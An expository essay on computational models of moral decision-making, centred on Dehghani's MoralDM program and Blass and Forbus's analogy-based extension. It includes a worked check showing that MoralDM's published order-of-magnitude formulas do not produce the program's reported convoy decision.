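Philosophers have debated a similar move called *consequentializing*, which means restating a non-consequentialist theory as a ranking of outcomes. In the method Portmore gives in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), whatever the original theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right becomes relevant to how good the outcome is. A ban on killing, for example, becomes a ranking that places "100 people die and I killed them" below "1,000 people die and I killed nobody". Portmore argues that this method works for any plausible theory.

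Paul Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* that Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics cannot be successfully restated as consequentialist theories. He says the restated theory either leaves out features that matter to the original, and so gives different verdicts, or includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

Portmore's thesis, as quoted in *Going Algorithmic*, is that the original theory and its restatement agree in their "deontic verdicts", meaning which acts they require, permit or forbid. Even if he is right, the thesis doesn't cover how anyone reaches those verdicts.

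A utility function can reproduce a program's verdicts without describing how the program reaches them. As an extreme example, one can assign a utility of 1 to the option any case-based program picks and 0 to every other option. Maximizing this utility reproduces all of the program's verdicts, but calculating the utilities requires running the program first. A score of 1 also gives a user no reason to accept a verdict, and it doesn't explain why an edit to the case library changes one.

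Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), thinks that if we can restate a theory this way, the more important question is whether we *should*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers consequentialize for three different reasons, and many objections apply to only some of them. Whether a modeller should do it also depends on the model's purpose. A utility function that predicts people's verdicts may be enough for forecasting, but understanding how people decide, or finding which part of a faulty program to fix, also requires knowing the procedure.

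### The closed-world argument

The attempts to adjust the utility function treat calculation as the standard that refusal must fit. Bennis, Medin and Bartels challenged that standard in a 2010 article on the costs and benefits of calculation and moral rules. They argued that calculation has an advantage under closed-world assumptions, which real decisions seldom satisfy. They restated the argument in their reply to commentators, *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes* (2010).

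Bennis and colleagues argue that researchers aren't justified in calling a participant's answer a mistake unless both make the same assumptions. A researcher who writes the convoy story assumes that only the two death tolls matter. But participants may bring in their own experience, beliefs and goals, and doubt that the toll is accurate or that the trucks will arrive.

A story with complete and certain numbers makes calculation look better than it is in real decisions. Suppose that diverting the convoy would lead local militias to stop protecting later ones, and 950 people would die as a result. A dispatcher who doesn't know this calculates a gain of 900 lives and causes a net loss of 50. Following the relief agency's rule against redirecting convoys, which grew out of earlier disasters, would have prevented the error. Bennis and colleagues write that such learning can come from natural selection,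 cultural transmission and personal experience, and that a person doing the calculation often has no access to the costs and benefits that shaped it. Barry Schwartz went further in *The Limits of Cost-Benefit Calculation* (2010), a commentary in the same journal issue, writing that closed-world assumptions "virtually never hold".

Bazerman and Greene replied in *In Favor of Clear Thinking* (2010) that this argument attacks a straw man, because modern decision analysts already count fairness, precedent, symbolic acts and even moral rules among the things people value. Bazerman and Greene also saw no evidence that moral rules generally lead to better outcomes than careful analysis. In their view, refusing to put a price on life doesn't avoid the trade-off, because every decision about how much to spend on safety sets a price anyway.

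Bazerman and Greene also doubted that participants' additions to a story are wise. They cite an experiment they ran with two colleagues, in which a drug company could raise the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9, or sell the drug to another firm that would charge $15. People who read about only one plan judged the company's own price rise more unethical, while people who compared both plans judged the sale worse. Bazerman and Greene conclude that people who consider one option at a time overuse moral rules. The reversal shows that the answers depend on the presentation, but not which answer is right. Putting two prices side by side draws attention to price, just as a single story draws attention to the act.

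Jonathan Baron raised a sharper objection in a blog post, *Moral rules* (2011). If participants refuse because they foresee consequences that the story leaves out, they should believe that refusing leads to the best result. Several studies have asked participants directly which option would have the best consequences, all things considered, and they admitted that they had chosen a different one. A modeller can't explain these participants' refusals by adding hidden outcomes such as the militias. The model has to either give weight to the act itself in its utility function or use a rule.

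Like Hooker, Baron thinks that consequences themselves can justify following a rule. In his example, someone who concludes that a terrorist attack would serve the greater good should remember how many earlier terrorists were equally sure and were wrong. The designer of a cost-benefit model could therefore also include the program's own record of mistakes among the probabilities, but a dispatcher facing a new kind of emergency may not have such a record.

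Bennis and colleagues replied that Bazerman and Greene, who had demanded evidence, had not themselves shown that cost-benefit analysis generally beats the careful use of rules. They compared an incomplete analysis to a sample from a population, which is a good guide only if it is unbiased, and cited research suggesting that people's estimates of costs and benefits are usually biased. They also accepted that neither calculation nor rules alone can explain how people decide or how they ought to.

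Both sides cited patients with brain damage, but the evidence gave neither much support. Bazerman and Greene pointed out that patients with emotion-related damage make more utilitarian judgments. Bennis and colleagues replied that such patients can often still analyze costs and benefits, yet make disastrous decisions in real life. But damage to emotion bears mainly on what Weber calls the affect mode, so a modeller can learn little from these patients about whether a person without brain damage who refuses is applying a rule.

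Tetlock and Mitchell interpret the experiments differently in *Situated Social Identities Constrain Morally Defensible Choices* (2010). They argue that most participants mainly want to give a defensible answer that makes them look both open to evidence and morally principled. If so, the answer should depend partly on who is listening, and neither kind of model normally includes the audience as an input.

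Bennis and colleagues pose a dilemma for enriched utility models. If the model includes only the outcomes in the story, its predictions are often wrong. But if the modeller adds fairness, precedent or rule-breaking after seeing the answers, the model can fit any result and so explains very little. The modeller can avoid this by fixing the weights using one set of stories and then predicting the answers to another. Recognition-based models need the same test, since a modeller who may add a new category after every wrong prediction can also fit anything. Dehghani, for example, added his rule about sacrifice after his survey in Iran had contradicted the earlier pattern.

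The closed-world argument does not automatically favor a recognition-based program either. Such a program also works from a description that somebody has written, and if the description omits a promise to the first camp, a rule about promises will never apply. A rule helps with missing information only if it came from experience with situations where that information mattered, so a rule that a programmer has just made up does not help.

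### The two kinds of model compared

The table compares the models in their plain forms, without constraints or special weights.

| | Cost-benefit model | Recognition-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Every option and outcome, a probability for each outcome, and utilities on a single scale | The features that identify a kind of situation, and a stock of rules, roles or decided cases |
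| Computation | Multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the results and selects the largest total | Classifies the situation or matches it to a case, then applies the answer that goes with it |
| Behavior in unfamiliar situations | Gives an answer whenever someone supplies the numbers, even if they are guesses | Applies the nearest rule or case, which may fit badly, or finds no match and gives no answer |
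| Explanation offered | The totals and the estimates behind them: "diverting saves 900 more people" | The rule or precedent and the features that matched: "diverting kills people, and killing is forbidden" |
| Typical failure | Omits a consequence or misjudges a probability, and recommends a harmful act with confidence | Misclassifies the situation, or keeps to a rule where following it is disastrous |

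## MoralDM worked through from story to decision

MoralDM contains both kinds of model. It adds up the lives saved and lost under each option, as a cost-benefit model would. But when a story involves a protected value, the program is meant to treat the two totals as roughly equal and choose by a rule or a precedent instead.

Dehghani's 2009 dissertation gives the fullest account of the program. An earlier version appears in a conference paper by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*. Both versions process a story in the same order:

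1. A language system translates the story into logic.
2. A magnitude module totals the good and bad results of each option and measures how far apart the totals are.
3. A rule module picks an option by applying general rules.
4. An analogy module, running at the same time, picks an option by comparing the story with earlier cases.
5. A last step combines the two answers.

### From English to logic

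The language system can't parse Ritov and Baron's convoy story as written, so an experimenter first rewrites it as four short sentences in simplified English. In this version, trucks are taking food to a camp, and 1,000 people in a second camp will die. You can save them by ordering the convoy to go there, but the order will cause 100 deaths in the first camp.

This rewriting already settles a moral question. Ritov and Baron wrote that 100 people would die "as a result", but in the simplified version the order *causes* the deaths. A reader of the original could see the choice as deciding whom to feed, but the program receives only the version in which somebody's order kills people.

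The language system then parses each sentence and looks up the words in ResearchCyc, a large database of common-sense facts. (MoralDM uses about 1.4 million of them.) If a word such as "in" has several meanings, the experimenter selects one from a menu. The output is predicate logic, a notation that names things and states how they are related. Stripped of its labels and code numbers, the convoy looks like this:

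- options: *order*, *inaction*
- *order* → 1,000 people saved
- *order* → 100 people die
- *inaction* → 1,000 people die

The system infers the option of doing nothing, which the story never mentions, because the 1,000 deaths are expected, while the rescue is merely something "you" can bring about.

Dehghani uses this system because researchers who write the logic by hand may choose, even unintentionally, the version that makes their model succeed, a danger he calls "tailorability". The language system reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since a person still writes the simplified English and picks the word meanings. In one of the tests described below, the system could not translate 8 of the 12 stories, so the researchers encoded those by hand.

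### Finding the protected value

The modeler stores a list of protected values for the culture that the program is simulating. In the convoy case, the relevant entry pairs *Person* with *Dying*. For each option, the program identifies the type of event that results and who undergoes it, then checks whether that pair is on the list. Both options match because people die either way.

The list applies to a whole culture, so the program returns one answer to the convoy story and can match only the majority's answer. The entry also doesn't distinguish causing a death from allowing one. The rule module makes that distinction later.

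### Comparing the totals

The magnitude module counts each person saved as +1 and each person who dies as −1. Ordering the convoy to the second camp scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and inaction scores −900. A cost-benefit model would divert the convoy based on these scores alone.

MoralDM goes on to ask how different the totals are. It uses order-of-magnitude reasoning, a method that engineers developed for comparing quantities roughly when exact figures are missing or unhelpful. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, simplify a system by the computer scientist Philippe Dague to three relations between two amounts, *A* and *B*:

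$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{almost equal:} \quad & |A-B| \le k \cdot \max(|A|,|B|) \\
\text{greater than:} \quad & |A| \le k \cdot |B| \\
\text{orders of magnitude different:} \quad & |A-B| > k \cdot \max(|A|,|B|)
\end{aligned}
$$

The number *k*, between 0 and 1, controls how sensitive the program is to quantity. A higher *k* makes more pairs count as almost equal. The first and third conditions are exact opposites, so one of them always holds, and the middle relation never affects the rule module's choice.

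The program calculates a starting value for *k* from the two totals, *a* and *b*, and then a step size, ε, from *k*:

$$k = 1 - \left|\frac{a}{b}\right| \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{1-k} & \text{if } k < \tfrac{1}{2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-k}{k} & \text{if } k \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

If the story involves a protected value, the program raises *k* to *k* + ε, which should make it less sensitive to quantity. If not, the program lowers *k* to *k* − ε.

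The causal structure of the story also changes *k*. In the dissertation, the program subtracts ε when an act redirects a threat and adds ε when it moves a victim. The numbers therefore get more weight when someone throws the bomb than when someone throws the guest, which fits Waldmann and Dieterich's results. Both earlier papers describe the opposite adjustment, but the dissertation's version is the better one to follow when rebuilding the program.

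These adjustments make no difference for the convoy, because Dehghani classifies both options as acting on the agent of harm and causing harm indirectly. The protected value alone therefore determines *k*.

### The rule module

The rule module now has what it needs, and it handles three situations:

- Without a protected value, it picks the option with the higher total.
- With a protected value and totals that are orders of magnitude different, it also picks the higher total. This exception is supposed to let a very large benefit override the protected value.
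- With a protected value and totals that are closer than that, it refuses the trade and picks inaction.

Dehghani describes the last method as selecting the option that doesn't violate a protected value, but the rule he prints for the convoy is slightly different. It selects an option if that option is inaction and involves a protected value, and if the totals are not orders of magnitude different. It doesn't check which option violates the value, and it selects leaving the trucks on course even though that option involves 1,000 deaths.

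The printed rule therefore builds in omission bias. In the version where you can cancel a colleague's order to divert the trucks, someone following the norm would cancel it, but the rule would again select inaction and let the order stand. In the terms of the CNI model, the rule reproduces a preference for inaction rather than obedience to a norm.

### Checking the printed example

In the publications' convoy example, the totals are 900 and −900, *k* starts at 0 and ε is 1. The protected value raises *k* to 1, so the totals count as almost equal, and the rule module leaves the convoy on course.

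The printed formulas don't give that result. The following check uses only the publications' own numbers and formulas, but none of the publications includes it.

The starting value is right, since 1 − |900/−900| = 0. But 0 is below ½, so ε = 0/(1 − 0) = 0, not 1, and the protected value adds nothing to *k*. Setting *k* to 1 by hand doesn't help either, because the totals are almost equal only if their difference is at most *k* × 900, and the difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800. The formulas therefore classify the totals as orders of magnitude different, the exception applies, and the rule module diverts the convoy. Most participants and the actual program chose the opposite, so the program's code must have done something that the formulas leave out.

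The problem comes from the minus sign, because each person counts both as a rescue under one option and as a death under the other, which turns a gain of 900 lives into a gap of 1,800. Any positive total paired with any negative one fails the "almost equal" test in the same way. Dropping the signs doesn't fix the example, because 900 and 900 are almost equal at every *k*, whereas Dehghani and colleagues report that without a protected value the two totals would differ by orders of magnitude.

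The formulas work better if the program compares the deaths under each option, 100 and 1,000. Then *k* = 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9 and ε = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

| | *k* after adjustment | Largest gap that counts as almost equal | Actual gap | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected value | 1.01 | 1,011 | 900 | Almost equal |
| No protected value | 0.79 | 789 | 900 | Orders of magnitude different |

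This is the behavior that the papers describe, apart from a *k* slightly above its permitted maximum of 1. (Capping it at 1 gives the same relation.) However, the death tolls have nothing to do with it. Before any adjustment, the largest gap that counts as almost equal is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, which is exactly the actual gap. The same thing happens with any two positive amounts when *a* is the smaller:

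$$k \cdot b = \left(1 - \frac{a}{b}\right) b = b - a$$

The formula for *k* places every pair exactly on the boundary, and ε then moves it to one side. 1 death and 1,000,000 deaths count as almost equal when a protected value is involved, while 999 and 1,000 deaths count as orders of magnitude different when none is.

The exception therefore almost never applies. Once the program has added ε for a protected value, no benefit is large enough to trigger it. If the program then subtracts ε because the act redirects a threat, *k* only returns to the boundary, where "almost equal" still holds. If the program subtracted ε twice, once for redirecting a threat and once for causing harm directly, the exception would apply, but it would do so whether the choice was between 999 and 1,000 deaths or between 1 and 1,000,000.

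Dehghani introduces the formula for *k* with the words "assuming that the relationship between the utilities" is comparable. A program could still use the exception if it first tested for this and skipped the formula when the amounts were too far apart. Neither the paper on order-of-magnitude reasoning nor the dissertation's chapter on MoralDM gives such a test. Anyone reimplementing the program should start by comparing *findInitialK* and *determineK*, the rules that set *k*, with the dissertation's appendix of rules.

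The error matters because the magnitude module is supposed to model reduced sensitivity to quantity. As printed, the module removes that sensitivity entirely, so the program applies a fixed rule whatever the quantities. Baron and Leshner's participants, by contrast, responded to quantities even when they held a protected value.

A builder could repair the module by choosing *k* in advance instead of calculating it from the totals. Suppose *k* is 0.95 whenever there is a protected value. Then 100 and 1,000 deaths count as almost equal, because the gap of 900 is below 950, and the convoy stays on course. If the second camp held 10,000 people, the gap of 9,900 would exceed 9,500, and the program would divert the trucks. The decision switches at 2,000 people, a prediction that an experiment could test.

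### The analogy module

While the rule module works, the analogy module compares the convoy with every case in its library. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that aligns the relations in two descriptions. An earlier case can supply an answer only if it passes these checks:

- Its similarity score, adjusted for the size of the story, is above a threshold of 0.45.
- Its totals stand in the same magnitude relation as those of the new story.
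- The intention behind the decision has the same moral value in both stories.

The 2008 version has only the first two checks. Dehghani added the third in the dissertation, where it is used mainly on Iranian stories.

In his example, the library contains the factory story, which sets 50 jobs against 500, and records the decision to leave the money where it is. The engine matches inaction in the factory story with inaction in the convoy story, the program treats both pairs of totals as almost equal, and the intentions don't conflict. The module therefore recommends leaving the trucks on course. If several earlier cases pass the checks, the program chooses the option that the most cases support and breaks ties by average similarity.

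The magnitude check is weaker than it seems. If a protected value always produces "almost equal", any two stories that involve one will pass the check, whatever their numbers. MoralDM could then use a precedent about 50 jobs and 500 jobs to decide a case about one life and a million lives.

To set the threshold, Dehghani picked four stories at random from those he would later use for testing, tried values from 0.6 down to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and kept the one that worked best. Because the test set included these stories, the analogy module's later scores look somewhat better than they would on new ones. He concedes that comparing a new story with every stored one is inefficient and unlike human memory. A 2015 extension of the program changed how it retrieves cases.

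### When the two modules disagree

| What the modules return | 2008 version | 2009 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | That answer | That answer |
| An answer from only one module | That answer | That answer |
| No answer from either | No decision | No decision |
| Two different answers | The rule module's answer | The answer of the closest earlier case if it is very similar, otherwise the rule module's |

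The difference in the last row can change the decision about the convoy. Suppose the library contains a closely similar story in which someone rightly gave up a few lives to save many. The rule module selects leaving the trucks alone, but the analogy module selects diverting them. The 2008 version leaves them alone, and the 2009 version diverts them.

Dehghani's description of this step doesn't give a number for how similar the closest case must be. If he reused the threshold of 0.45, the program would follow the analogy module in every disagreement, because a case below 0.45 never produces a recommendation. The program would then have gone from always following its rules over its precedents to always doing the reverse.

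After each decision, the program can store the story with its answer and the reasons for it. This lets the library grow without anyone writing new rules, but a bad decision could also become a precedent. The researchers avoided this in their first experiment by storing only correct decisions. They needed the human participants' answers to know which decisions were correct, and a program working on new problems would not have those answers.

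### Tests against participants' answers

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice of most participants in the original experiment. Besides the tests in the conference paper and the dissertation, there was a run on Waldmann and Dieterich's stories alone, which Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues report in *MoralDM*.

| Source of the stories | Stories | Whole program | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
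|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritov and Baron, Waldmann and Dieterich | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Ritov and Baron | 12 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Of the 8 stories, the analogy module missed the first because its library was still empty, and two more because their causal structure was unlike anything in the library. In one of these two, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others. The rule module answered all 8 correctly, so the analogy module did not raise the score.

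In the set of 12 stories, by contrast, the rule module failed on four, and the analogy module answered three of those. One of the three was about Israeli settlements. The program had no rule for recognizing that land can be a protected value for Israelis, but it found a similar story about a nature preserve and carried over the answer. On this set, analogy alone scored as well as the two modules together.

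Dehghani concludes that the program needs both modules, and the results give this limited support. The rule module can work with an empty library, and the precedents can cover stories that nobody wrote rules for. But in the set of 12, the program attempted each story with a library that held the answers to the other 11. The rule module could not solve four of the stories, so the stored answers to those four must have come from another source.

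For the bomb stories, the *MoralDM* paper describes participants as choosing between throwing the bomb and throwing the guest, and it scores the program on which of the two it chooses. But each of Waldmann and Dieterich's students rated only one version of a story, so none of them made that choice. The program's 4 out of 4 shows that it ranks the two acts in the order that the average ratings imply, but not that it would give the students' answer to either version by itself.

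The researchers also say they chose stories in which most participants preferred the option with the smaller total. A program that always picked the smaller total would have scored 8 out of 8 on the first set. Because of this selection, the program never had to let a huge benefit override a protected value in these sets, so the tests could not have exposed the problem with *k*.

### What a larger case library changed

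Dehghani and colleagues also tested whether the analogy module improves with experience. They took the 8 solved stories from the first set and built every possible library of one to seven stories, 254 in all. They then ran the module with each library on the stories missing from that library. The 8 single-story libraries produced 56 tests.

As the libraries grew, the share of correct answers rose (correlation 0.97) and the share of stories with no answer fell (correlation −0.95). The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant. The 25% is 2 wrong answers in only eight tests, because there are eight possible libraries of seven stories and each leaves one story to test. The 18% for the smallest libraries is about 10 out of 56.

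With more cases, the module found a usable match more often. Most of its extra answers were right, but its errors did not become less frequent. Where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in a hospital, a designer might prefer that the module answer less often, and could raise the similarity threshold to make it do so.

Dehghani also argues that the experiment shows the system shifting from calculation to recognition as it learns more moral stories. But the researchers ran the analogy module on its own, so the experiment didn't measure what the whole program would do. The rule module had already solved all 8 stories correctly without any precedents, by recognizing protected values rather than choosing the highest total.

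### A sacrifice rule for Iranian answers

A modeler can make MoralDM represent a different culture by changing its list of protected values, for example by adding nature for the Menominee. The modeler can also add that culture's stories to the case library or write new rules.

Dehghani needed a new rule because most of the Iranians who held life sacred would have diverted the convoy, while the existing rules keep it on course. He therefore added what he calls the *sacrificial-deontological* mode, which selects an option if it meets these conditions:

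- The option involves a protected value.
- It has the highest total of the available options.
- The culture regards sacrifice for the affected group as a moral act.

For the last condition, the modeler stores the fact that sacrifice for *persons* is moral. People die if the convoy is diverted, but diverting it has the higher total and benefits people, so the program now diverts it.

The rule doesn't capture the difference that Dehghani sees between sacrifice and cost-benefit reasoning. Its second condition is a cost-benefit calculation, and the other two only determine when the program may use it. The rule also doesn't test how much better one outcome is than the other, so it would let 999 people die to save 1,000. Someone who felt the loss of a sacred value might well refuse to do that.

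With the new rule, the program matched the Iranian participants on all four survey stories. Human life was the only value that most participants held sacred, so Dehghani treats the other three stories as ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The program picks the option with the higher total in those three, and the sacrifice rule makes it pick that option for the convoy too. A plain cost-benefit model would therefore give the same four answers.

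The minorities would have been a harder test. Of the participants who held fish species sacred, 81% would still have opened the dam. To simulate them, a modeler would add fish to the protected values. But the stored fact about sacrifice mentions only persons, so the sacrifice rule would not apply and the program would keep the dam shut. The modeler could add a similar fact for fish, but would then have to explain why forests have none, since 89% of participants with a protected value for forests refused the trade.

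### Running the Iranian stories

Dehghani's last simulation uses precedents instead of a new rule. He stored the original stories of the wrestler, the boy soldier and the farmer in the library, and gave the program the altered versions that his participants had read.

The check on intentions matters here. In the original stories, the hero's choice is known, and the language system infers that he intended its consequences. The logic for the wrestling story also contains a statement that risking one's status to help the opponent, intending to make the old mother happy, has high moral value. In the altered versions, the character hasn't chosen yet, so the system works out what the character would intend under each option.

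In the table tennis version of the wrestling story, losing on purpose would still help someone in need. The story is similar enough to the original and the intention passes the check, so the program recommends losing. When the mother wants expensive clothes for herself, the story still scores above 0.45, but the intention no longer has the same moral value. The program therefore rejects the precedent and uses the rule module's answer, which is to win.

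This result depends on the method for settling disagreements. The rule module recommends against the sacrifice in every version. Under the 2008 method, its answer would have taken precedence over the analogy each time, so the program would not have recommended a sacrifice from any of the stories.

Dehghani reports that the program distinguished between the versions as the Iranian participants did. It matched the direction of the main effect, choosing the sacrifice when only the setting had changed and rejecting it when the reason had changed. But the earlier experiments counted an answer as correct only if it matched the majority, and by that standard the program was wrong in 4 of 11 versions. It rejected the sacrifice in three versions of the wrestling story where 65%, 82% and 68% of Iranians chose it, and in one version of the farmer's story where 56% did. In one more version, the participants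 split evenly.

The most awkward figure, 82%, comes from the version that changed both the sport and the mother's reason. Dehghani suggests that this version reminded participants of other stories about sacrifice. If so, the program could not have made the same comparisons, because its library held only three stories. Adding those other stories would directly test his explanation.

To simulate the American participants, he removed the three stories. The program then rejected the sacrifice in every version, and so did most of the Americans.

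This last result depends on a change in whose benefit the program counts. In the convoy story, the totals cover everyone whose life is at stake. In the Iranian stories, the rule module picks the option that brings the most benefit *to the main character*, so it has the farmer run to the station instead of standing in front of the train, because that is safer for him. If the program counted the passengers as it counts the refugees, it might choose the sacrifice by calculation alone, without any Iranian story in its memory.

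## Retrieving and comparing earlier cases

MoralDM can decide the convoy story by using a story about factory jobs, which has no camps, trucks or deaths. The Structure-Mapping Engine makes this possible by comparing how the parts of two stories are related, as well as what they are. A harder problem is a stored story that looks like the new one but has the opposite answer. Waldmann and Dieterich's two bomb stories look almost identical, yet people tend to accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the guest. A program that has stored the answer to one of these stories must avoid copying it to the other.

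### Aligning two stories by hand

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed structure mapping in 1983 as a theory of how people draw analogies. On this theory, people line up the relations that two situations share, then carry over what they know about the familiar situation to the new one. The Structure-Mapping Engine does the same with stories written in logic.

Dehghani describes three kinds of element in these stories. An *attribute* describes one thing, as in "this is a bomb". A *first-order relation* connects things, as in "you move the bomb". A *higher-order relation* connects whole statements, as in "moving the bomb causes a guest to die".

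Suppose a program has to judge the patio version of the bomb story, and its library holds two decided cases. The table lists the main statements in each case except the threat, which is the same in all three.

| | Train onto a side track (stored) | Bomb onto the patio (new) | Guest onto the bomb (stored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | You move the train | You move the bomb | You move a guest |
| Death | Moving the train causes two passengers to die | Moving the bomb causes a patio guest to die | Moving the guest causes that guest to die |
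| Rescue | Moving the train causes ten passengers to survive | Moving the bomb causes nine guests to survive | The guest's death causes nine guests to survive |
| Right choice | Move the train | Unknown | Do nothing |

The train story fits the patio story well. If the train is paired with the bomb, the two passengers with the patio guest, and the ten passengers with the nine guests, then every statement about the act, the death and the rescue in one story has a counterpart in the other. These pairs are called *correspondences*.

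The other bomb story is a poor match. If we pair the two bombs, the acts don't match, because you move the bomb in one story and a guest in the other. If we pair the bomb you move with the guest who gets thrown, the acts match, but that guest can't also be paired with the guest who dies on the patio. The rescues don't match under either pairing, because the act causes the rescue in one story and a death causes it in the other.

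The engine scores the quality of a fit. It gives each correspondence an initial score, then adds part of each matched relation's score to the scores of the things that relation connects. Matches in a connected structure therefore score higher than the same number of isolated matches. Gentner calls this preference *systematicity*.

In a simplified example of the effect, each matched statement earns 1 point, and each matched "causes" relation adds half a point to each of the two statements it connects.

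- **Train and patio:** the act, the death, the survival and two "causes" all match, for 5 points. The two "causes" add 2 more, for a total of 7.
- **Guest and patio:** only the death and the survival match, for 2 points. Three attributes also match, because both stories have a bomb, a guest who dies and a group of guests who live. The total is 5.

*Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), which extends MoralDM, divides the score by the score the engine would give for aligning the new story with itself. Here the divisor is 10, so the train story's normalized score is 0.7 and the other bomb story's is 0.5.

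This lead is easily lost. If the encoder adds three more details that only the bomb stories share, such as the color of the bomb, the maximum rises to 13. The train story still scores 7, but the other bomb story now scores 8 and ranks first. A program that prefers deep structure can still choose a superficial match when the descriptions include too many incidental details.

The last step produces the answer. The train story includes the statement that moving the train is right, and the patio story has no matching statement. But moving the train matches moving the bomb, so the engine proposes that moving the bomb is right. Such a guess is called a *candidate inference*. The engine makes these guesses from anything connected to the structure the two stories share. If the train story also recorded that a signal had failed before you moved the train, the engine might propose a failed signal in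 the restaurant. A program therefore needs some way to reject bad inferences.

### Filtering the library first

Dehghani's tests used 8 or 12 stored stories, so it was easy to align a new story with each of them. A hospital with 10,000 decided cases would need 10,000 alignments for each new question.

Human memory seems to work differently. Blass and Forbus cite research by Forbus, Gentner and colleagues that found surface similarity makes people more likely to remember a story, while structural similarity best predicts whether they draw inferences from it. The Iranians' responses to the farmer's story fit these findings. Experts are less likely to retrieve cases that match only on the surface.

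MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", is a model of memory that separates these two steps:

1. It summarizes each story as a *content vector*, which counts how often each kind of object and relation appears.
2. It multiplies the new story's counts by those of a stored story, entry by entry, and adds up the products. After doing this for the whole library, it keeps the three stories with the highest totals, or fewer if the others are far behind the best.
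3. The Structure-Mapping Engine aligns the remaining stories with the new one. MAC/FAC returns up to three of these alignments, again dropping any that score far below the best.

With 10,000 cases, the program now does 10,000 quick multiplications and at most three alignments. This saving comes from the filter that runs before structure mapping. The survey *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to structure mapping itself, but MoralDM already used structure mapping when it compared every case.

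The filter is fast because it leaves out who does what to whom, but this means it cannot distinguish the two bomb stories. Both contain one "move", two "causes", one death, one survival, one bomb and two mentions of guests, so their vectors are identical. Multiplying the matching counts and adding the results gives 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 12. The train story shares only the relations with the patio story, so its total is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the first stage ranks it below the misleading bomb story.

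This may do no harm in a library of two stories, since both can go on to the second stage. But if the library held thirty stories about throwing people onto bombs in restaurants, they would take all three places, and the train story would never reach the second stage, where its structure could be recognized.

### Merging similar cases

One remedy is to store fewer surface details. The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) merges similar cases into a *generalization*. When a case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the closest item in the library. If the similarity score is above a threshold, SAGE merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the new case separately and may merge it with a later one.

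A generalization keeps all the facts from its members and gives each one a probability equal to the share of members that contain it. Suppose SAGE has merged the train story, the patio story and a story about diverting a torpedo. In all three, the act causes both the deaths and the rescue, so those facts have probability 1. The bomb appears in only one of the three, so it has probability ⅓. An abstract object takes the place of the bomb, the train and the torpedo. When the Structure-Mapping Engine compares a new story with the generalization, it uses only facts whose probability is above a cutoff, so a cutoff of ½ would exclude the bomb.

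This works only if SAGE merges the right stories. If the two bomb stories arrive first and the threshold is low, SAGE may merge them. The restaurant, the bomb and the guests then have probability 1, and the two ways of causing the rescue have probability ½ each, which is the reverse of what is needed for moral judgment. Blass and Forbus note that good generalizations depend on cases arriving in a suitable order.

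Frequency is also a poor measure of moral importance. If the victim consented in only one case out of ten, consent has probability 0.1 and falls below the cutoff. The generalization then leaves it out as an exception, even if it decided that case.

### A test on eight confusable stories

Blass and Forbus tested these methods on eight stories by Waldmann and Dieterich, in four pairs like the two bomb stories. In each pair, the majority approved of acting in one version and disapproved in the other. Each story therefore had the same answer as three others and the opposite answer to four, including the other version in its pair. The researchers left out their other dilemmas because the right answer to all of those was "do nothing", which a program could get right by chance.

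They tested each story with every possible library drawn from the other seven, in random order. For one story, that makes 127 libraries with at least one case. The program searched each library in four ways:

| What the program searched | Correlation between library size and accuracy | Trials needing a second retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizations only | 0.40 | 25% |
| Generalizations and single cases | 0.295 | 25% |
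| Single cases only | 0.32 | 35% |
| Every single case, without a filter | 0.40 | Does not apply |

Searching only generalizations was exactly as accurate as exhaustive matching, which Blass and Forbus treat as the best achievable result. With libraries of up to four cases, the three filtered methods did not differ reliably in accuracy. With five to seven cases, searching only generalizations was more accurate than searching only single cases or a mixed library, except at seven, where the mixed library was also perfect.

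Misleading cases explain part of the gap. Accuracy dropped slightly as the library gained more stories with the opposite answer (correlation −0.11), but only when the program could retrieve single cases. Blass and Forbus suggest that merging cases into generalizations removed details, such as the bomb or the trolley, that could mislead the filter. In support of this, the program rejected fewer matches when it searched only generalizations, and the number of rejections did not grow with the library.

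The experiment is weak evidence of how well the filter would work with a large library. The filter can pass three cases, and if the program rejects them all, it retrieves up to three more from the rest. The program can therefore consider as many as six of the seven cases, so the filter was unlikely to miss the right one both times.

### What the program already knew

The stories also reached the comparison stage with much of the moral work done. Blass and Forbus corrected some of the logic by hand, for example to state that passengers die when a trolley hits their bus. Rules then worked out several facts about each option:

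- whether it involves a protected value
- how many people it affects
- whether it is an action or an omission
- whether it prevents another harm, and if so, whether the harm it causes is the means of preventing the other one or a side effect

The researchers added two more facts to each solved case. One gave the right choice, and the other justified it by listing the features above.

Blass and Forbus conclude that the program followed the principle of double effect "without being given it explicitly". That principle permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. The researchers did not write the principle as a rule, but they supplied the distinction between means and side effects as a ready-made feature, and the justification in every solved case mentioned it. The program had to learn which value of the feature went with which answer, a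 much smaller task than discovering that the distinction matters.

It may also be the wrong distinction. Waldmann and Dieterich's students approved of diverting the train in the looped-track story, where the victims are a means. A program that learned from these eight stories would probably advise against diverting it. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that other findings cast doubt on double effect, but they use it as the simplest account of the results they simulate.

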